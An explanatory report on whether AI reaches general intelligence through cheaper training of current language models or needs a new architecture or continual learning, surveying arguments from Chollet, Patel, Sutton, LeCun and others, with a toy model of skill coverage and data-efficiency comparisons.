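# Whether AI Becomes General Through Cheaper Training or Needs a New Kind of System

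## The question and the two answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, though researchers define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The question in this report concerns generality, which is the range of tasks a system can do, or can learn to do at acceptable cost, including tasks its makers did not prepare it for.

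A programmer might have an AI assistant that writes excellent software, yet have to remind it every morning that the billing system depends on an old database and that nobody may restart a certain server on a Friday. A new human colleague would need to hear this once or twice, and after six months would know much about the company that nobody had explained. Would more and cheaper training fix the assistant, or does it lack something that such training cannot supply?

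Researchers give two broad answers. The efficiency view is that current systems become general as the cost of training each additional skill falls. The break view is that generality requires a new kind of capability, learning method or architecture.

### How a current model is made and used

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training changes them in small steps until the network's output is useful. The architecture is the structure of the network and its memory, as distinct from the data and the training procedure. Most current language models use some version of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

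Training begins with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Developers then add more specialised stages. The most relevant here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards behaviour that succeeded. A task setting together with its checker is called an RL environment. For example, a developer might take a code repository that lacks a feature and have a thousand copies of the model try to write it, each in an identical sandbox.

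The developer then releases the model with its weights frozen, so nothing a user types will change them. The model can use only the parts of a conversation that are in its context window, the text and other input it can consider at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the publication Transformer, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels.

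A model can learn a task from material in that window, with no change to its weights, as OpenAI's researchers showed with GPT-3 in 2020. This is called in-context learning, and it is how the assistant learns about the billing system at nine in the morning. The next day's session starts with an empty window. Some products save notes from earlier chats in a separate database and put them back into the window when needed, but this works only for facts that a person or program recorded.

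Letting a model's weights change during use would be one route to continual learning, which means learning from new experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. One problem is abuse, since users could teach a shared model to be racist. A more serious problem is that a network spreads its knowledge over the same weights, so training on something new overwrites what was there. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, for more than 35 years. Developers can partly remedy it by mixing old material in with the new, or by attaching a small set of extra trainable weights to a frozen model (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). According to Transformer, the added weights are adequate for small updates but can't handle larger changes of skill.

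### What "cheaper training" and "break" can mean

Cheaper training can mean that a model needs less data or practice to reach a given level of skill (better sample efficiency). It can also mean that the model needs less computing to reach that level, or that the total cost falls, including the wages of the people who write exercises and build RL environments. The amount of data, computing or money needed can fall while another of the three rises.

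Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), for instance, treats software progress as a fall in the computing needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge compares Alibaba's model Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Millidge considers their architectures and training set-ups practically identical, and attributes Qwen3's vastly better performance almost entirely to training data that is larger and much closer to the tasks on which developers measure their models. The same skills came to need far less computing. It is less clear whether they came to cost less money, since Millidge also describes billions of dollars going to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions and worked answers. The comparison also gives no reason to think that Qwen3 learns more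 from each example than Llama 2 did.

Millidge acknowledges that the essay rests on experience in the field and offers no detailed measurements, but proposes a way to test where the gains come from. The test would train a 2022 and a 2025 architecture on data from each year, with computing held fixed.

The word "break" also covers several different proposals. Some critics want to replace the transformer with a new network structure. Others would keep the transformer if its weights kept changing during use, which would change how the system learns. Others point to a missing capability, such as reliable work over very long contexts, and leave open how engineers should supply it. Any of these might fix the problem with the programmer's assistant. A context window long and reliable enough to hold every working day since the assistant arrived would fix it with frozen weights and a familiar network.

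At this point the two views begin to overlap. Attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, originally needed so much memory on long inputs that long context windows were impractical. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a 2019 variant that used less memory but performed somewhat worse, and later variants that recovered most of the lost performance. These variants changed the structure of the network. They were introduced to save memory, but they also gave models a capability that earlier ones lacked in practice, so they could count as evidence for either view.

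Scale makes the two answers even harder to tell apart. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the efficiency gained in pretraining over the last decade came from innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computing. Such an innovation may look like a modest saving on a small model and like a different class of system on a very large one.

To be worth arguing about, the break view must claim that without certain new parts, training of the present kind will stop short of generality or cost too much for anyone to finish. Hardly anyone disputes the weaker claim that future systems will contain new parts.

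### The bet on more training

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes the leading AI companies' bet and explains why he doubts it. The bet is that a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks, across thousands of varied RL environments, will acquire general problem-solving skill, such as the ability to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

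Believers in the bet have answers to the obvious objections. Models learn from data perhaps a million times less efficiently than people do, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The important thing is how quickly the finished model learns within a session, and that has been improving as companies do more RL training. Learning within a session may also make continual learning unnecessary. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model could be given six months' worth of experience in its context window, which engineers have already lengthened a great deal. Believers also cite a precedent, which is that many supposedly fundamental problems in natural language processing were solved once companies put enough computing into language models.

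A more industrial form of the argument requires less of the model. A company looks for economically valuable skills that its models lack, builds data and environments for them, adds these to the next big training run, and repeats. The resulting system might never learn from as few examples as a person does, but it could still automate most jobs within a decade or so. If training on more and more varied tasks widens the range of untrained tasks a model can manage, each new skill should need less special preparation than the one before, until a few examples are enough. AI is also taking over parts of this process, starting with the programming. If the company and its models are counted as one learner, that learner went from weak to strong mathematics faster than any student does.

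Even if present systems can never become general, they may speed up AI research enough to bring their successors forward by decades. People who make this fallback argument accept the break view's premise that generality needs a new kind of system, and disagree only about how long it will take to arrive.

The industrial argument is strong largely because it does not need a theory of intelligence. It requires that giving every major job the kind of training that mathematics and coding have had be cheap enough, and that training on some tasks carry over well enough to others. Sarma and colleagues describe a more theoretical companion argument, which they call "continuation and sufficiency". The regular relationship between computing, data and performance has held over several orders of magnitude, and the argument's defenders see no principled reason for it to fail at any particular scale.

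### The charge that a core of learning is absent

Millidge draws the opposite conclusion from the same pipeline. In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems by questioning specialists and writing their rules into programs by hand. Millidge sees paying specialists for thousands of worked examples and training a model to imitate them as the same approach on a larger scale. On this view, if frontier models need this much prepared material, they must still lack the "critical core of learning" that an AGI would have, and covering every human skill this way would be excessively expensive and very slow.

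The inference is open to challenge. Companies buy expert data because it is worth paying for, but that doesn't show that models could not learn without it. Human professionals also go through long and costly training.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little sense in training them beforehand to use Excel or a web browser, and if they won't, AGI is not close. His best example is a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages (a type of immune cell) or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply overlooks why human workers are valuable, which is that they don't need custom training for every small task. In his view, nobody will pay for a training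 pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

A company that expects human-like learners in five years still has good commercial reasons to sell Excel skills today, which weakens the dilemma. Patel grants that it makes sense to train fluency with common tools once, for everybody. This objection doesn't apply to the macrophage example or the programmer's billing system, because both involve skills too local to be worth including in a central training pipeline.

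His essay of June 2026 adds an argument about which skills companies can train. It is easy to check whether a model has ordered goods or filed taxes correctly on a computer, yet progress on such tasks had been slower than in coding. Patel suspects that checkability is only half of what RLVR needs. A task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. A code repository allows this, unlike Amazon's live checkout page. Developers can work around this by building replicas of popular websites, and he expects computer use to improve greatly once AI can build the replicas itself. But nobody can build a replica of an election campaign, a court case or the first ten years of a rocket company. Each produces its result only once, after months or years, and no one can rerun events to see which decision mattered, so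 a learner has to get by on little data.

For these fields, the efficiency view now depends on transfer, meaning that skill from replayable tasks must carry over to tasks that nobody can replay. Patel calls this an open empirical question but offers a hint that the answer is unfavourable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told him that performance may degrade when a company trains a model at a short context length and then serves it at a long one. Patel reasons that if short tasks do not prepare a model for long ones, office exercises will hardly prepare it to build a business. A remark about context length is weak evidence for that conclusion, as Patel partly admits. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also describes techniques that extend a model trained mostly on short texts to long ones, so even in this narrow case skill partly carries over.

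Patel's last objection is that even if a model became a brilliant manager within one enormous context, what it learned would stay in that session unless it got back into the weights. Storing everything in an ever-growing context would not scale, he argues, and would forgo the compression that helps people to generalise from experience. Companies use some 30–50% of their computing to serve users, and the models learn almost nothing from it, though that is where they encounter real organisations and make their real mistakes. This is a convincing argument that frozen weights are a wasteful way to reach generality, and it gives companies a strong reason to want continual learning. It does not establish that a system with frozen weights could never be general.

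Other critics think the network itself is at fault. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained his objection in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* (2025). Current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass from input to output, and he considers circuits a poor way to represent concepts. He argues that they have to be enormous to represent a concept even approximately, so they need vast amounts of data and still end up with gaps. As an example, he notes that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. Russell also called the gains since GPT-4 incremental. That has turned out to be wrong, but his argument about circuits does not depend on it.

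Despite his doubts, Patel expects AGI within a decade or two. He thinks continual learning will arrive as in-context learning did, with a striking but limited first version followed by perhaps five to ten years of improvement before it reaches human level. Such a gradual break from current systems could look much like ordinary progress from year to year.

### Who stands where

Amodei is the clearest public representative of the efficiency view. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. He said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas forecast a satisfying solution in 2026. Both treat continual learning as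 a problem that can be solved soon. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI comes closer to saying that it never needed solving, because he thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free".

Yann LeCun has consistently held the opposite position. In February 2025, while still chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has since left to found AMI Labs. His proposed architecture, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, whereas a language model predicts the next word. He hopes to use JEPA to build a world model that a system could use to foresee the effects of its actions.

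Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is harder for supporters of the efficiency view to dismiss, because his early work did much to establish scaling. In late 2025 he agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle. He divided the field's recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and said it was now returning to research, "just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The same article notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The sceptics share a conviction about what human minds have that language models lack.

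Both camps can find arguments in Rich Sutton's work. "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods with a lot of computing usually beat attempts to build in human thinking, and scalers treat it almost as a motto. But it is also an argument against relying on hand-made expert examples to train models. Several start-ups that hope to replace language models are building on Sutton's own field, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

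Sam Altman of OpenAI seems to have changed his position. At the start of 2025 he claimed to know how to build AGI. Fourteen months later he said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find", with a gain as big as the one transformers brought over their predecessors, according to *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* by Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. Marcus presents this as a concession, but in the quoted words Altman bets only that a better architecture exists, not that AGI requires one. Altman also spoke of using AI to look for it. Marcus counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who no longer believe in pure scaling, but quotes nothing from him. DeepMind did announce at the start of 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world, which fits either view.

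The survey result that sceptics cite most often comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reported this figure. Live Science presented the result as a judgement on language models, although the panel had asked about current AI approaches more broadly.

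The survey's 475 respondents chose which themes to answer. According to AAAI (2025), only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied systems, and 36% answered those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter whose panel Rodney Brooks of MIT chaired. Both chapters include a warning about self-selection. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76% figure covers only some of the 475. Reasoning models were new at the time of the survey, so "current approaches" meant something different from what it would mean today. "Scaling up" also leaves out the cheaper methods and better data on which the efficiency view relies, so a respondent could reject scaling alone and still expect today's kind of system to become general.

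Surveys about AI timelines are newer but bear on the question only indirectly, since a late date could reflect a belief that current systems lack something essential or just an expectation that training AI in many occupations will take a long time. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers polled in 2023 gave 2047 as the median year for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, and the 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a different milestone, AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with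 an outstanding record) chose 2047.

### What each view predicts

Both camps expect scores on established benchmarks to keep rising, so rising scores do little to show which is right. Sarma and colleagues would instead test whether improvements from training runs costing $10 billion or more extend to novel tasks and long, multi-step problems. Other kinds of evidence also help distinguish the two views.

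| Kind of evidence | Expected on the efficiency view | Expected on the break view |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Limits on present systems turn out to be limits of cost, and costs fall | Some skills stay out of reach at any feasible cost for frozen weights or for present networks |
| Comparison with human learning | The data gap narrows, or matters little because one training run serves all users | The gap persists and decides the outcome wherever data is scarce |
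| Cost accounts | Each further skill costs less than the last | Costs stop falling once the easily checked and replayed tasks run out |
| Experiments on transfer | Training on some tasks helps with more and more distant ones | Gains stay close to the trained tasks |
| Experiments on context and memory | Long windows and stored notes can stand in for months of experience | Performance decays with length, and lasting skill requires changes to the weights |
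| Tests on unfamiliar tasks | New models improve without preparation for the particular test | Scores rise after targeted training and drop again on a fresh test |
| Frontier systems in use | Models spread into untidy jobs without special training for each workplace | Models excel at checkable work and stall where local knowledge matters |

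## Arguments from theory: can a trained system cover everything?

Whether training can make a system general depends partly on how generality is measured. One could count the tasks a system can already do, or measure how readily it learns new ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued for the second approach and gave a formula for it.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

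Chollet, then at Google, argues that ordinary AI tests are weak because developers can get a system to any level of skill at a particular task with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with many other things. A chess program may lack such abilities, because its makers may have given it only what it needs for chess. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how much the final test differs from what it practiced.

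Leaving out some detail, each task adds this amount to a system's score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The score is the average over all tasks in the chosen range. Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. Prior knowledge is the share of a solution that the system contained before training started. Experience is the share that training supplied, counting only information that was relevant and new to the learner. If a fast learner absorbs everything in a hundred-exercise course from the first ten exercises, only those ten count against it, while all hundred count against a slow learner that needed them.

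Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the solution that a programmer would still have to add to the starting system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

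Chollet measures these amounts by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the solution. No general method exists for finding that program, so nobody can calculate the score exactly, and he offers the definition as a guide for research. For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and both began with a tenth of the solution. If one needed another tenth's worth of experience and the other needed nine tenths' worth, the first scores five times as high, other things being equal.

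This makes efficiency part of generality. Every real task offers a limited amount of data, and a learner that needs a million examples will never acquire a skill for which only a hundred exist. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) concludes that a more intelligent system, in Chollet's sense, is also more general, since it can acquire a broader range of skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that Chollet's definition covers all of intelligence, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

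Efficiency in Chollet's formula refers to how efficiently a system uses information. The formula has no term for money or computing, although Chollet mentions computing, time, energy and risk as possible additions. A company could therefore use better chips to make training a thousand times cheaper without improving its system's score.

Chollet also separates the process that learns from what it produces. In his terms, a network with frozen weights is normally a "skill program", and the intelligence belongs to the training process that made it. This fits the industrial argument for more training, which counts a company and its models as one learner. By his measure, such a learner might be very inefficient, but it could still acquire every skill anyone wants, provided that spending on training can produce each one.

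### Are people general?

Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. People pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. They are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), denying that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that are not particularly difficult to write play much better than he does.

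Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis compares the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and says the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

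The paper also relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem covers all conceivable problems, including those with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about share a great deal of structure, so the theorem does not rule out one system that covers them all. Chollet concludes from it only that a learner has to make assumptions about its world, and he attributes human efficiency to inborn assumptions. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that one system might handle both protein folding and laundry folding as well as specialists do if it develops specialised parts inside. Some large models already do this by sending different inputs to different subsets of their weights. Allowing for such a system greatly weakens the case against a single general product.

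Their alternative goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns, and they acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology. The limited range of human abilities does matter for the efficiency view, because a company that wants to automate human work need not aim at every computable task. However, the paper also describes the space of possible skills as effectively unbounded, and a company that trains skills one at a time would never cover them all.

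The same paper repeats LeCun's argument that current language models cannot work reliably over long stretches. If each token has a small chance *e* of being wrong, an answer of *n* tokens has probability (1 − *e*)^*n* of containing no errors. With one error per thousand tokens, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. Models that write and test code repair their errors. Patel noted in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that by October 2025 models had coded entire working applications. This would be nearly impossible if errors accumulated in this way.

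### A toy model of coverage

A simple model with illustrative numbers makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose every skill is worth $1 million, so a company trains a skill only if doing so costs less than that. Training costs follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median is $10 million and the standard deviation is one power of ten, so about two thirds of skills cost between $1 million and $100 million. The skills worth training are the 16% that cost less than $1 million, which is one standard deviation below the median. Each time training becomes ten times cheaper, the whole curve moves down by one standard deviation.

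Suppose instead that 30% of skills cannot be trained in advance at any price, and that the rest cost the same to train as before.

| Cost of training | Coverage if every skill is trainable | Coverage if 30% of skills are not |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16% | 11% |
| 10 times cheaper | 50% | 35% |
| 100 times cheaper | 84% | 59% |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 98% | 68% |

When the untrainable skills are included, coverage stops near 70%, however cheap training becomes. But coverage grows by the same factor from one row to the next in both cases, so no one could tell from the growth rate alone whether coverage has a ceiling.

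The missing skills would also affect a larger share of jobs than their number suggests. If each job needs ten skills and the gaps fall at random, a system that covers 98% of skills could do about four in five jobs without help, while one that covers 68% could do about one in fifty.

A skill that is very expensive to train can be hard to distinguish from one that can't be trained at all. If the spread of training costs were two powers of ten instead of one, 16% of skills would remain uncovered after training became 1,000 times cheaper, even if every skill were trainable. Whether a skill is worth training also depends on its value. Recognising immune cells on one laboratory's slides might be worth $1,000 to that laboratory. In the original model, at the lowest training cost in the table, only 16% of skills with that value would be worth training. A system can therefore lack many small, local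 skills even though each one is trainable.

The model also assumes that the cost of training each skill is independent of the others. If training one skill makes related skills cheaper to train, costs will fall faster as coverage grows. All of this is consistent with the efficiency view as long as the share of skills that can't be trained is small, while the break view is correct only if that share is large.

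### Skills nobody can practise in advance

Patel's argument that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable is a reason to think the share is large. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had stated a similar condition in a post quoted by Simon Willison (2025). Karpathy wanted an environment to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start, efficient, so that many attempts are possible, and rewardable.

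Resetting matters because the training compares attempts made from the same starting point. If sixteen copies of a model try to fix the same bug and five succeed, comparing those five with the eleven that failed shows which choices helped. An election campaign can't be rerun from the same starting point, so there are no other attempts to compare it with.

A final result also carries very little information. Patel estimates that a model learns about one bit per attempt from a reward based on the outcome, even if the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. One bit is the most that a pass or a fail can convey, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) applies the same reasoning to month-long projects, from which a model would learn about one bit per month.

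These are strong objections to learning from outcomes alone, but people also learn along the way. Before the election result comes in, a campaign manager notices which volunteers turn up, which leaflets end up in the bin, and what voters say on the doorstep. Patel himself makes this point about animals, which take in far more from their surroundings than a reward at the end. He also attributes the need for so many repetitions to the poor sample efficiency of current training. A method that learned from everything a model observes would need fewer repetitions, and many skills that now look untrainable would be trainable, though expensive.

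Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that this misses a deeper problem, which is that the data for most tasks of interest does not exist, and even the most efficient learner gets nothing from no data. He guesses that without the internet, AI would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to get as far as it has at coding. Most other work still has no comparable source of data. Many people have described how to close a funding round or given advice about it, for example, but the written record does not contain the steps someone took to close one. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. Reed suggests that training a model on what people write about other kinds of work is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

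He does not expect simulation to fill the gap. A simulator needs a way to recognise success, and automatic checkers are imperfect even in programming. He says human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding test. The problem is worse in markets, because sellers can learn what customers will pay for only by offering it to them, so no data centre could have that information beforehand.

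Reed aims this argument at people who expect AI research inside a data centre to lead quickly to superintelligence, and he says part of it is a guess. The argument works well against them, but it does not show that trained systems can never acquire these skills. By the same reasoning, a founder could never close her first funding round, because she has no dataset of funding rounds either. She has general knowledge, some advice, and what she learns from the first three investors who turn her down. If people can manage with that, the lack of data means that a learner must be able to use scarce experience as it arrives.

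Reed concludes that companies will have to deploy AI throughout the economy to get the data. For example, a company that wanted a model to run restaurants might start by collecting the emails and accounts of people who have run them, or by building a simulated restaurant, and then learn from the first hundred restaurants that its model managed badly. That would move some skills out of the untrainable share, but only as fast as restaurants open and fail.

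### A world bigger than the learner

Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have a more general reason to expect gaps. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents their "big world hypothesis" as the claim that in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it can never fully simulate the world and must act on a partial understanding. They argue that more computing power does not solve this, because the world becomes more complex at the same time. Part of that added complexity comes from other people's computers, which are also part of the world.

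*Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the research institute MIRI, observes that an agent is part of the world it would have to model. An exact model of the world would therefore include an exact model of the agent, which would already be as big as the agent itself.

Whether growth helps an agent depends on how quickly it grows compared with its world. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) analyses this for a decision maker with limited memory. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the world, the loss from mistakes falls towards zero. If it grows no faster, the decision maker ends up ignoring almost all the possible states of the world, even though its memory keeps growing. Sutton and Javed in effect assume the second case. The mathematics cannot establish which case describes AI companies and the economy.

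*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the hypothesis by treating the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation. One example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that change according to their neighbours and can carry out any computation. Any agent inside such a world has less capacity than the world itself. The agent's goal is "interactivity", which means behaving in ways that grow more complex while remaining predictable from its own past experience. An agent that stops learning does worse at this than it could.

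The result depends heavily on that goal, which rewards continued learning more or less by design. A frozen system with a narrower purpose may do well. The proof requires an internal state that keeps changing, but that state need not be a network's weights. Although the paper compares it to a network's parameters, the contents of a growing context window would also qualify until the window is full.

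In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton concludes from the hypothesis that the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary, because all learning is continual. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way, so they have a stake in this approach. In the same interview, he calls training on synthetic data a big mistake. A news report in The Next Web (August 2026) notes that his objections concern simulations of other people's minds and of the physical world. They are much weaker for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer and companies already train on generated examples.

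The "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024) supports the opposite view. If it holds, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, training in ever richer simulations is likely to converge on the underlying process that generates reality, and an agent could then move from simulation to the real world with no further training. But knowing the general laws of the world would not tell an agent that a particular company forbids restarting a certain server on Fridays. The big world argument is most convincing for facts like this, which are too numerous and change too often to be trained in beforehand.

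### Training a system to learn

Supporters of the efficiency view have a good reply to all three arguments. A company does not have to train every skill in advance if it can train a system that learns the missing ones when it needs them.

Training a network to predict text already does some of this. If a long document describes an invented country, the network's weights can't already contain the name of the capital. But if page 2 gives the name, a network that retrieves it from there will predict page 40 better than one that does not, so training strengthens the connections that do the retrieving. The next document has a different country and a different capital, so remembering the old name doesn't help, but the same procedure for finding relevant facts and patterns and applying them does. Over many documents, the weights come to hold that procedure.

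When someone uses the finished model, the context window supplies the details of the task. The network stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache and uses them, through attention, to process later tokens. So a note about the billing system changes how the model handles everything after it, much as a change to the weights would. RLVR can further improve how the model uses its context, because a model that tests its guesses, keeps notes and corrects itself within a session will solve more tasks.

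The training run, a slow learner, has thus produced a faster one that works inside a single session. According to the essayist Gwern, practice on many different tasks gives the model good initial assumptions about new ones, so it needs far fewer examples. In Chollet's terms, the company has trained a skill program that is itself an intelligent system to some degree.

Learning within a session changes the toy model. If it can supply half of the skills that nobody can train in advance, the ceiling rises from 70% to 85%. Small local skills also become affordable, since showing a model some slides costs almost nothing compared with a training run. Patel has doubts about present systems, but he is encouraged that in-context learning appeared without anyone designing it, because training rewarded good use of long sequences. He suggests that models might learn to learn over longer periods in the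 same way if information could pass between sessions.

### How deep learning in a session can go

Skills learned in context may stay shallow. A model can learn an unfamiliar game from a page of rules and play it passably, but it cannot become as good at chess as the strongest human players by reading and practising within one session. Deep skill has so far come from training that changes the weights, above all reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In-context learning is quick, but it is limited by the training that produced it, which has mostly been text prediction. Present hardware could give each user's copy of a model a changing memory as large as a small network, but no one knows how to train a model to fill that memory with skills as deep as those RLVR puts into the weights.

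Chess may be an unusually hard example, since mastering it takes much more computing than mastering most other skills. Few office jobs involve anything like it. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises a broader doubt, that examples in the context only help a model retrieve ideas it learned in training. Its evidence, which is now old, was that models in 2025 struggled with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles Chollet designed.

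In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines training a model on data with all linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. For each token a transformer computes, information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers, so the model would have to work through the whole chain of ideas in that limited number of steps. It would then have to do so again for the next token, because its weights have not changed. A human student might need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she studied, and by the end she would find the early chapters easy.

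A commenter on the essay replied that a model can write down what it has worked out. The text re-enters at the bottom of the network, so a conclusion from the top layers can become the starting point for the next step. If the model wrote an explanation of matrices suited to it, its lower layers could process the idea at once and build on it. Byrnes answered that notes are only more material to study, like a textbook, and that a beginner given her own future notes would still need weeks to learn the subject.

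As Byrnes says, nobody has run this experiment. The reply does show that the number of steps has no strict limit, since a model can always write more, but it leaves open whether models can write good enough explanations. The commenter agreed that current ones are bad at this. Another participant asked what would happen if the first layer could use the last layer's results for the previous token. That would be a modest change to the transformer, and if it solved the problem, both camps could fairly claim to have been right.

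A shallow skill also doesn't have to stay in the context. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) describes how developers can move what a model has learned into its weights by training it to respond without its notes as it did with them. The essay leaves open whether combining such methods will be enough or whether something more fundamental has to change. It also warns against treating continual learning as a requirement for everything. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but language models have still reached new insights.

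A more direct remedy for hard tasks could be for an AI to build its own training data. A model that detected a weakness in its work could write a few thousand practice problems, add a program to check the answers, and train on them. People would probably benefit from doing this more often too. But much more of this preparation is worthwhile for an AI, because what one copy learns can be transferred to every other copy, while one person's exercises usually help only that person.

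This largely answers the chess example, because the rules are known, a program can play any number of games, and each game has a clear result. It is a weaker answer to Reed's cases, where the AI would have to write exercises for work it does not yet understand and could not tell a good exercise from a useless one. An AI that can study for itself could therefore acquire deep skills wherever it can check its own practice, and pick up local facts from its context. But deep skills such as political judgement, or a sense of which business will succeed, are hard to practise, so an AI would have to learn a great deal from very few real cases to acquire them.

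## How much more data AI needs than people, and why

People at least sometimes learn from a few real cases, and nearly everyone in this debate agrees that current AI training needs far more data than people do. The disagreement is over how large the gap is in a fair comparison and what causes it.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words by age 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, which Patel rounds up to nearly a million. (Counting each word as one token overstates the gap slightly, because many words take two or more.) *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong,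 lists figures for open models that fall within this range. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as much language as a person takes in by 18, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, about 180,000 times as much.

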